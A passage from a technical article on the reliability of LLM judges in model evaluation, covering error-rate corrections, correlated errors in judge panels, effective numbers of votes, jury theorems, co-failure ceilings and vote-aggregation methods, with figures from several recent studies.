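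All 14 models both wrote and judged feedback, which produced a 14-by-14 table of acceptance rates. Jain and colleagues modelled each entry with the distortion formula, using one unknown θ for each writer and an unknown q1 and q0 for each judge. Although the table had 196 entries and there were only 42 unknowns, the scores estimated without human labels were off by as much as 15.8 points, probably because good writers and lenient judges both raise acceptance rates.

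The researchers then added a penalty for departing from the scores and error rates that the human labels had established. Calibrated on five labelled models and tested on the sixth, this regression had a largest error of 1.2 points. The largest error was 17.6 points for a single judge and 2.8 for the best way of combining the judges' votes. (The 17.6-point error came from a judge that was too strict. It put Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%, when the true figure was 92.8%.)

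The regression's 1.2-point error is less impressive than it looks. It is an average over six tests, each on one held-out model, while the 2.8 points for voting are the largest of six errors, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The labelled models also had similar scores, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4%. Predicting each model's score as the median of the other five, without any judge, would have been off by 1.8 points on average, only 0.6 points more than the regression.

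It also works only if each judge's error rates stay the same no matter which model wrote the feedback. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

### When error rates do not carry over

The correction formula still works if the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the new model's answers, because q1 describes only the correct answers and q0 only the wrong ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by varying the share of correct answers in the calibration set while keeping the test set fixed. The formula's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while a competing method that calibrates continuous scores was off by up to 14 points. Prediction-powered inference is also sensitive to this change, which is one reason it needs labels for the model under evaluation.

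A change in the error rates themselves is much more damaging. Suppose a new model's mistakes are more convincing, and the invented judge rejects 30% of them instead of 40%. A true score of 60% now appears as 85%, and the correction, still using the old rates, returns 71%. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the general formula. If q1′ and q0′ are the judge's rates on the new model, the corrected score is off by

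[θ(q1′ − q1) + (1 − θ)(q0 − q0′)] / (q1 + q0 − 1).

The order of two models reverses when the worse model's error exceeds the better one's by more than the true gap between them.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of this difference were:

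| Method | Estimated difference in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged scores without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using the same rates for both models strengthened the wrong conclusion, and estimating them separately gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the correct direction but too large a gap. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern.

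Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, and the difference in J between models, as a warning sign. This would have worked in biology. In maths, the two models were nearly tied (a true difference of 0.3 points) and J did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge, and both intervals excluded zero. So a reassuring value of J is not enough to justify sharing error rates when models are close.

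A judge's error rates can also vary with the length of an agent's logs, and some agents produce much longer logs than others. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled runs by web agents, in which three judges recognised 84 to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third but only 18 to 48% in the longest. Length may not be the cause, since long runs probably differ in other ways too. In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues gave the correction formula the judge's exact average error rates. Its estimates were still off by up to 24.5 points, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. Combining the judge's verdicts with human labels for a random sample of each agent's runs, much as in prediction-powered inference, kept the bias below 0.3 points.

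A judge's error rates can also change with the prompt, even when the same models are answering. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and tested how different follow-up prompts affected the number of made-up claims. An automatic scorer combining fixed rules with an LLM judge agreed with the reference labels on 92% of 288 responses. But the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six prompts. In a larger comparison, the scorer's rate of made-up claims was 9.3 points higher when the prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it was neutral. The reference labels showed a difference of 2.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

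The flagging rates are rough because each prompt had only 48 responses and the reference labels came from another LLM. Neither limitation changes the principle that the error in a comparison is the judge's bias in one condition minus its bias in the other. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to that difference. Correcting each condition separately didn't solve the problem. For another pair of prompts, it gave an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

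### Using limits on the judge's errors

A developer often knows roughly, but not exactly, how often a judge errs. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use that knowledge to better estimate a model's true score from a small set of labels. Their method finds the score and error rates that make the observed labels and verdicts most likely, considering only error rates within a plausible range. This range is calculated from the labels to contain the true rate with 75% probability, so it narrows as labels accumulate.

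In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model outputs, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods including PPI++. Handling answers separately by the judge's confidence level raised the reduction to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

The method introduces some bias. Shen and colleagues prove that if it fixes the error rates at wrong values, the estimate stays wrong no matter how much data is added. For a model that is usually right, an error in q1 distorts the estimate most, because most of the answers are correct. The method also needs labels for the model under evaluation. It reduces the number needed, but it does not make labels from an older model safe to reuse.

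Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the distortion formula to convert a limit on true failures into a limit on judged failures. They tighten this second limit to allow for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates, which keeps the risk of passing an unsafe model at a chosen level, such as 5%. In simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, every practical method rejected acceptable models more often than a test given the judge's exact error rates. Having to estimate those rates accounts for most of the disadvantage of using an imperfect judge in this setting.

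Without labels for the new model, a developer can still report a range. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows how limits on a judge's error rates translate into limits on the true score. Suppose q1 is 0.95 and earlier studies put q0 somewhere between 0.30 and 0.50. The correction formula then gives:

| Judged score | Range for the true score |
| --- | --- |
| 81% | 44% to 69% |
| 84% | 56% to 76% |
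| 91.5% | 86% to 92% |

The third model is better than the other two, even if the judge's true-negative rate varies between models within those limits. The first two could be in either order. Ameur and colleagues propose listing every rank that remains possible for each agent on a leaderboard. The limits have to come from human labels or other outside evidence, and they must be wide enough to cover a model whose outputs nobody has labelled yet.

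## Why a panel of judges is worth fewer votes than it has members

A developer who doubts a single judge can ask several and take the majority verdict. The case for this goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, which has two premises. Each judge must be right more often than chance, which for accept-or-reject verdicts means more than half the time. The judges must also be independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether an answer is correct, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's. If both premises hold and the judges are equally accurate, the majority is more accurate than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

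If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right on 51.2% of items (0.8³) and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right 98.0% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy, however, when each judge is wrong more often than right. If nine independent judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 26.7% of the time.

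### The effective number of votes

LLM judges tend to be wrong about the same items, which breaks the second premise. To measure the damage, score each judge 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right. Let φ be the correlation between two judges' scores across items, averaged over all pairs, and let σ² be the variance of one judge's scores. For a panel of k judges, the share of the panel that is wrong has variance

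σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

For n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Survey statisticians use the same formula, usually credited to Leslie Kish, when people from one household or district give similar answers. The panel is worth k votes if φ is 0 and one vote if φ is 1. As k grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/φ. With φ = 0.4, nine judges are worth 2.1 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 2.5.

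This number measures how much the votes vary, which does not determine how often the majority is right. Suppose nine judges are each right 80% of the time, with φ = 0.42. If they all copy one another on 42% of the items and decide independently on the rest, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But φ is also 0.42 if each judge is right 95% of the time on three quarters of the items and 35% of the time on the remaining quarter. The majority is then right about 79% of the time, slightly less than a single judge, and a larger panel would do worse. Voting corrects scattered errors, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely on items that mislead most of the panel.

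A correction for correlation can still predict a panel's results well if it models how accuracy varies between items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* used such a correction to predict majority-vote results to within two percentage points.

### Nine models, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation directly, using a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The panel judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, judges decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two observations. Each item in these three datasets has labels from 100 people, and the most common label counts as correct. In RewardBench, judges choose the better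 of two responses, and each pair has a fixed answer.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean error correlation φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy predicted under independence | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

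The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on MNLI, well within chance, and lost to its best member on the other three datasets. The nine models gave a unanimous verdict on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would almost never be unanimously wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 items (a co-failure rate of 5.1%), when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

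The predictions in the last row already partly account for difficulty. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed on them, then simulated independent votes using each judge's error pattern in each group. On MNLI, using three groups explained only 6.8% of the gap between the prediction and the panel's actual accuracy, and using ten explained 13.5%. But disagreement among people is an imperfect measure of which items are hard for models. A better measure would probably explain more of the gap, but it would not make the panel more accurate.

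Panels of five judges were worth 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding the other four judges raised this by only 0.22. In six of nine cases, removing one judge from the full panel raised its accuracy. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the models' outputs more random left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

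Newer models do not seem to have changed this. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the three language datasets. By the same calculation, the 32 models together were worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI.

Human labels are more independent than the models' verdicts, but they still share errors because some items mislead most people. When Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, they were worth 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. A realistic target for nine models is therefore perhaps four to six independent votes, and they reach about half of that. The comparison favours people somewhat, because their own labels determine which answer counts as correct.

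### Are the shared errors really errors?

Suppose 49 people label an item "neutral" and 47 label it "entailment". A model that answers "entailment" is wrong only by the convention that the majority label is correct. If the models all apply the labels in the same way, but slightly differently from the people who labelled the data, the calculation counts their agreement as correlated error.

The 51 MNLI items that every model got wrong give this objection some support. Thirty-six of them came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. In about half of the cases, the models answered "contradiction" when people preferred another label, so the models may apply that label more broadly than people do.

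But the effective number of votes stays low even where convention should matter less. The nine models were worth 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the correct response does not depend on a vote among annotators.

Li and colleagues addressed the objection more directly by comparing the models with the full spread of human labels instead of the most common one. The combined answers of all 32 models came as close to that spread as the labels of 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Adding an unlimited number of similar models was projected to raise these figures only slightly, to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A second measure, of how varied the models' departures from the human labels were, gave 4.2 to 6.5, but it is more generous because varied departures can still average out to something far from the human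 labels.

Convention therefore seems to inflate the number of errors, and perhaps the correlation between them, but it doesn't seem to explain why nine models are worth so few votes. Correlation also hurts the panel less on clearer tasks. The panel fell 22 points short of the prediction for independent judges on MNLI but only 6.8 points short on RewardBench, where the judges made fewer errors.

### Why models make the same mistakes

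If two models both answer a four-option question wrongly and pick among the wrong options at random, they will agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs of models on the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, agreed 60% of the time on average when both were wrong. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But some pairs agreed far more often than average. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

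Shared origins partly explain why models agree on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, this agreement was 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher for models from the same company. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so 13.5 points more often than two average models, while coming from the same company added only 2.2 points.

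Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure designed to separate similarity from accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 81% of questions simply because both are usually right. The measure subtracts this expected agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

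The similarity measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that models assign to each option instead of only their final choices. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend.

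Neither study shows what causes the similarity. Obvious candidates are overlapping training data and convergence on the same way of solving problems. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, because two good models can give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up more of their remaining "errors". That would exaggerate the trend, but it can hardly explain similarity among weaker models, which make plenty of real mistakes.

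Similarity between models also affects which models a judge favours. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers without a reference. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B, for instance, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Kim and colleagues found that a judge that marks against its own answers overrates weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrates stronger ones. Similar judges on a panel would share much of this favouritism.

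Choosing judges from different companies does little to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, the mean error correlation was 0.44 for models of the same family and 0.39 for models of different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. A panel of the best model from each family was worth only 1.93 votes, fewer than an average panel of seven (2.09), because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

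### When a panel is still worth having

Two years before the nine-judge study, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, reported that three small models judged better together than GPT-4 did alone, at about an eighth to a seventh of the cost. The panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three question-answering datasets, the judges had a reference answer and decided whether a response contained it. The figures are Cohen's kappa with human verdicts:

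| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

This is compatible with Kohli's result because the comparisons are different. The panel clearly beat GPT-4, but it barely beat its own best member on two datasets and did worse than it on the third. GPT-4 was a weak baseline, scoring below every panel member on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. It seemed to use its own knowledge when it only had to compare two answers, and a prompt telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel had a clearer advantage over its best members in ranking models on a set of hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, where its scores correlated with the public ranking at 0.917, compared with 0.883 for theirs.

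Developers without labelled data have a practical reason to use a panel, because they don't know which judge is best. Qwen3 32B was the most accurate of Kohli's nine judges on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI and RewardBench. On MNLI, a judge picked at random would be right 67.5% of the time on average, and the panel was 4.5 points more accurate.

Averaging also reduces biases that differ between judges, but not a bias that every judge shares. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that groups of three different models had 37% less bias than a single judge when rating sentiment, and 35% less when rating toxicity. In Verga and colleagues' tests, individual judges tended to overrate their own answers the most, and the panel's errors varied less from one evaluated model to another than any single judge's did.

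A developer who has labels can choose members whose errors differ. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. In all eight cases they tested, some replacement raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made its errors more varied. The models they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the ones they added ranked 15th or lower. The gains may be partly luck, because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, but they show that choosing the most accurate judges does not always produce the most accurate panel.

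### What better weighting can recover

A majority vote gives every judge the same weight. If the judges are independent, the best weight for each one is

log[q1q0 / ((1 − q1)(1 − q0))],

where q1 is its true-positive rate and q0 its true-negative rate. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer gets 2.6 times the weight of one that is right 70% of the time. When correct and wrong answers are equally common, it can outvote two such judges but not three.

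In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate q1 and q0 without labelled answers. The method starts with something like the majority verdicts as a provisional truth and estimates each judge's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to improve the provisional truth, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Its weakness is that it assumes the judges make their errors independently. If most of the panel shares a mistake, the provisional truth contains it too, so the method overrates the judges that made the mistake and gives less weight to a judge that avoided it.

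Kohli found little benefit from either approach. Dawid–Skene lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items raised accuracy on MNLI to 72.2% and changed nothing elsewhere. A third method, which weighted judges to offset the correlations between them, raised accuracy by 1.4 points on RewardBench and lowered it by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

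Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, report much larger gains. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes how neighbouring magnets influence one another. Here, each pair of judges has a coupling, a number that is positive if the two tend to accept the same answers. Let J_j be 1 if judge j accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it. The evidence that the answer is correct is then

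log-odds = b + Σ a_j J_j + Σ b_jk J_j J_k,

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The term b_jk is the difference between a pair's coupling on correct answers and its coupling on wrong ones. If the couplings are the same for both, the pair terms disappear. What remains is a weighted vote, but one that takes account of correlation when it estimates the weights and the cutoff for acceptance.

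An extreme case shows why the pair terms can matter. Suppose every judge accepts half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so a single verdict is uninformative. Suppose also that nearly all the judges vote the same way on a correct answer, whether to accept or reject it, but split evenly on a wrong one. Then even a near-unanimous rejection suggests that the answer is correct. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a rule using this pattern becomes almost perfectly accurate as the panel grows, while a rule that assumes independence can do no better than always guessing the more common label. They prove a similar but smaller gap for judges that are each better than chance.

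The method was tested with ten judges on three tasks: deciding whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a news summary is accurate. Like Dawid–Skene, it learned from the votes alone.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising model, same couplings for both labels | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
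| Ising model, different couplings for each label | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

Part of the conflict with Kohli's findings comes from the methods tested. Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting both ignore dependence between judges, and Kohli did not try an Ising model. The nine-judge study's claim that no weighting scheme could extract a third vote therefore goes beyond its evidence. The formula for effective votes applies to an equally weighted average, and a rule that uses patterns of agreement can do better.

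The tasks probably matter as well. In the table above, nearly all of the improvement comes from the simpler Ising model, which is still a weighted vote, so most of the gain must have come from better weights and a better cutoff. About half of the summaries were correct, yet the majority vote was right only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that most judges shared a strong lean towards accepting or towards rejecting. Moving the cutoff can correct such a lean. The lean is smaller when judges choose between two responses in random order, as on RewardBench.

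Balasubramanian and colleagues compare their method only with other voting methods and do not report the accuracy of the best single judge. In Kohli's data, the best single judge beat every voting method on three of the four datasets, so an Ising panel might still be less accurate than its best member.

All of these methods are limited when they learn only from the judges' outputs. *VoirDire* (2026) proves that it is impossible to determine from those outputs alone whether judges agree because they recognise quality or because they all prefer, say, long answers. Its method compares the judges' responses to paired versions of an answer that differ in a superficial feature, such as length or formatting, and then reduces the influence of whatever changes in those responses with that feature. This raised accuracy by up to 5.3 points over existing ways of combining judges.

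## When every judge makes the same mistake

Condorcet's theorem treats each juror's vote as separate evidence about the truth, but real jurors all see the same evidence. An innocent person's hair, blown to the crime scene by the wind, can mislead all of them, and adding jurors doesn't help. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, changed the theorem's assumptions to account for this. They proved that as the jury grows, the majority verdict converges on what the evidence suggests, so its accuracy can't exceed the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

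Their model has three premises:

- The truth affects the votes only through the evidence. Once we know what the jurors saw, knowing whether the defendant is guilty doesn't help predict how they vote.
- The jurors are independent given the evidence. Once we know what they saw, one juror's vote doesn't help predict another's.
- The jurors are competent given the evidence. Whatever the evidence is, each juror is more likely than not to vote as an ideal observer would. This imaginary observer interprets the evidence as well as possible but does not know the truth.

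The proof applies Condorcet's argument to one body of evidence at a time. With the evidence fixed, the votes are independent and each probably matches the ideal observer's vote, so the majority vote of a large enough group almost certainly matches it too. When the evidence misleads the ideal observer, the majority almost certainly makes the same mistake.

Suppose the evidence misleads in 10% of cases and each judge matches the ideal observer 80% of the time. A single judge is right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, where the last term covers cases in which the judge misreads misleading evidence and is right by luck). A majority vote is right 81.7% of the time with three judges and 88.4% with nine, but adding more judges can't raise accuracy above 90%.

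The cap also limits how much a unanimous vote can show. If the evidence misleads in 10% of cases whether the answer is correct or wrong, and a share p of all answers is correct, then an answer that a huge panel unanimously accepts is correct with probability

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

Suppose every judge on a panel makes the same mistakes, and each judges 90% of correct answers and 90% of incorrect answers accurately. The probability that an answer the panel approves is correct is then 98.8% when nine in ten answers are correct, 90% when half are, and 50% on a hard problem set where one in ten is. In Condorcet's model, where judges err independently, the probability would approach 100% in all three cases as the panel grew.

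### Judges that read the same justification

The LLM judges on a panel usually all read the same answer and justification, which correspond to the courtroom evidence. If the ideal observer always picks the more probable verdict, the panel's accuracy has the same ceiling as that of a single judge who sees that material. Adding judges can bring the panel closer to that ceiling but cannot raise it.

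Giving each judge only part of the material does not remove this limit. In the working-paper version, *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2002), Dietrich and List point out that their result still holds if some jurors miss part of the evidence. It also holds if jurors deliberate before voting, because the discussion becomes part of the evidence they share.

A panel can accept a wrong answer when the misleading justification contains nothing that reveals the error, for example because it relies on a document the judges can't see. The ideal observer would then accept the answer too.

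Alternatively, the justification may contain a flaw that a careful reader could find but most judges miss. This violates the competence premise, so a larger panel is more likely to accept the wrong answer. If this happens on another 15% of items in the example above, the panel's accuracy approaches 75% instead of 90% as it grows. The independence premise is also doubtful, since LLM judges may misread the same passage in the same way. The cap is therefore an optimistic estimate of an LLM panel's accuracy.

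### The co-failure rate

Nobody can consult the ideal observer, so this cap is hard to measure. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses a limit that a developer can estimate from labelled items. The co-failure rate, β, is the share of items on which every model in a group is wrong. Any rule that chooses among the members' answers has an accuracy of at most

1 − β.

All members are wrong on a share β of the items, so a rule that chooses among their answers can have an accuracy of at most 1 − β. This limit applies to majority votes, weighted votes, routers (programs that pick which model should answer each question) and cascades (which run a cheap model first, then a stronger one if the first model's confidence appears low). A perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever some member gives one, would reach exactly 1 − β. The largest possible gain over the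 best member is therefore the share of items that this member gets wrong, minus β.

The proof does not cover a system that can give an answer none of its members gave, such as a model that reads the members' answers and writes a new one, or a rule that overturns a unanimous verdict. An Ising model could overturn one when near-unanimous rejection is a sign that an answer is correct.

A low β raises the ceiling but doesn't make the panel any good. If one judge accepts everything and another rejects everything, one of them is always right. β is then 0 and the ceiling is 100%, yet their verdicts contain no information. Real panels can also fall far short of their ceilings. Kohli's nine judges had a β of 5.1% on MNLI, which put their ceiling at 94.9%, but their majority vote was 72.0% accurate.

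### Why pairwise correlations do not reveal β

Chen proves that for three or more models, the error correlations between pairs do not determine β. The proof uses three judges that are each wrong half the time. In every row below, any two of the judges err independently.

| How many judges are wrong | β | Ceiling | Majority accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None on 1/4 of items, two on 3/4 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
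| Varies, with all three fully independent | 1/8 | 87.5% | 50% |
| One on 3/4 of items, three on 1/4 | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

In the top row's panel, judges A and B each err at random half the time, and C is wrong when exactly one of them is wrong and right otherwise. C's errors show no connection to A's alone or to B's alone. But whenever any judge is wrong, exactly two are, so the majority is wrong three times in four. The ceiling is still 100% because the three are never all wrong. Reversing the rule for C gives the bottom row, where the majority reaches its ceiling.

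All three panels also have the same effective number of votes, because the average error correlation is 0 in each. For any three judges, if each pair is wrong together on a share d of the items, the majority is wrong on a share 3d − 2β. So if d stays fixed, the majority is more accurate when β is higher. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are pairwise independent, the majority's accuracy can be anywhere from 88% (β = 0) to 96% (β = 4%).

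### Measuring co-failure in 67 models

Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 of the 330 problems that every model had attempted. That gives a β of 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%.

To see whether pairwise correlations could have predicted this, Chen used the kind of model that appears in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026). Each LLM has a hidden score on each question, partly shared with the other LLMs and partly its own, and it answers wrongly when the score falls below a threshold. If r is the correlation between two hidden scores and α is each LLM's accuracy, Turkmen and colleagues prove that the error rate of an unlimited panel approaches

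Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 80% accurate with r = 0.5, this is about 12%, so the panel never gets above 88%.

The same model predicts that the share of questions on which every LLM fails (β) shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, because each added LLM's own part of the score provides another chance of a correct answer. With the correlation measured on MATH-500, the model predicted a β of 2.1% for 67 LLMs. The observed rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4), and using a separate correlation for every pair barely changed the prediction. Chen attributes the gap to questions that all the LLMs get wrong together, a pattern that pairwise correlations cannot represent.

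The result on programming problems was similar. All eighteen models failed on the same 5 of 63 hard problems (7.9%), about three times the predicted rate. Chen kept only problems whose official solution passed the tests, so impossible tests probably didn't cause the failures, but the rate is based on only five problems that every model failed.

β depends heavily on the form of the question. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, they never all failed the same question. After Chen removed the answer options from the same set of questions, 18 models all failed the same 10 of the 79 that could be fully marked (12.7%). Five LLM judges marked the answers by majority vote. Requiring all five to accept an answer would have raised β to 24.1%, and requiring only one would have lowered it to 3.8%. With only four options and 52 models, at least one model will probably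 pick the right option by chance. Accept-or-reject verdicts have only two options, so a low β for a large panel of judges may also reflect chance as much as competence.

Even a high ceiling is useful only if a developer can tell which member to trust. On a mixture of four easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time and a perfect selector would have been right 96.7% of the time. Chen tried four routers on this set:

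- A simple statistical router using the words of the question captured 9% of the 4.4-point gap, with an interval from −67% to 50%.
- Two more elaborate routers did worse than always using the best model.
- GPT-5-mini, shown each question and a description of every model's strengths, chose the best overall model every time and so gained nothing.

Chen concludes that a question's wording reveals little about which model will get it right. The routers were tested only with the 15 models, so a router might do better with all 67.

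### Solving separately instead of judging

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports a much more encouraging result for panels whose members solve the problem themselves. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Models from other families, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then solved the same problem once each without seeing those solutions or each other's. The method picks the solution whose final answer matches the panel's most common answer.

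On AIME-2024, a maths competition with 30 problems, the most common of Qwen's 12 answers was right on 11 problems (36.7%). The panel's choice was right on 17 (56.7%), as many as a perfect selector could have got from the same solutions. When Qwen scored its own solutions and picked the best, it got 9 right (30.0%). The panel's gain over Qwen's most common answer was 7.2 points on a larger set of olympiad problems but only 2.6 points on GPQA, where it could have been chance.

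Part of the gain may come from adding stronger solvers. To test this, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from one model at the same average accuracy. The mixed panels still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME-2024. The error correlation was 0.68 between answers from one model and 0.47 between answers from models of different families. Liu also found that voting does not beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in strength. That fits with Chen's results, because Chen compared panels with their best member, while Liu mainly compared them with repeated answers from one model.

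The theorem about shared evidence helps explain why solving the question separately works. The solvers read the question but not a possibly misleading justification, so each has to reason on its own. They still share the question and probably much of their training data.

Liu's data also give a reason to doubt Chen's β for MATH-500. Qwen made 12 attempts at each of the 500 problems and solved all but seven at least once. Chen's pool included a version of the same model, yet all 67 models supposedly failed on 17 of 330 problems, at least ten of which Qwen solved in Liu's test. Chen's best model scored 83.6%, while Qwen's most common answer was right 95.2% of the time in Liu's test. Qwen had the advantage of 12 attempts, but strict marking or limits on answer length probably account for some of Chen's shared failures. If all 67 models had failed on only seven problems, β would be 2.1%, about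 what the pairwise model predicted, although that prediction would change too.

### What accept-or-reject verdicts lose

When several models solve a problem separately, they can all be wrong and still give different answers, which warns the developer that something is amiss. The warning disappears only if they all give the same wrong answer. The share of items on which this happens is the shared-error floor. Liu estimates it from the members' average accuracy a, their average error correlation φ, and s, the probability that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer. For k models,

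floor = sᵏ × Π [(1 − a)m + j] / (m + j), with m = 1/φ − 1,

where Π means multiplying the terms for j = 0 up to k − 1. The product is the predicted co-failure rate, on the assumption that the chance of a correct answer varies between questions according to a beta distribution. The factor sᵏ is the probability that all k wrong models give the same wrong answer.

An accept-or-reject verdict on a given answer can be wrong in only one way, so judges that are wrong about the same answer all give the same verdict. This means s is 1 and the shared-error floor equals β. The table shows the difference for models that are 80% accurate with an error correlation of 0.4.

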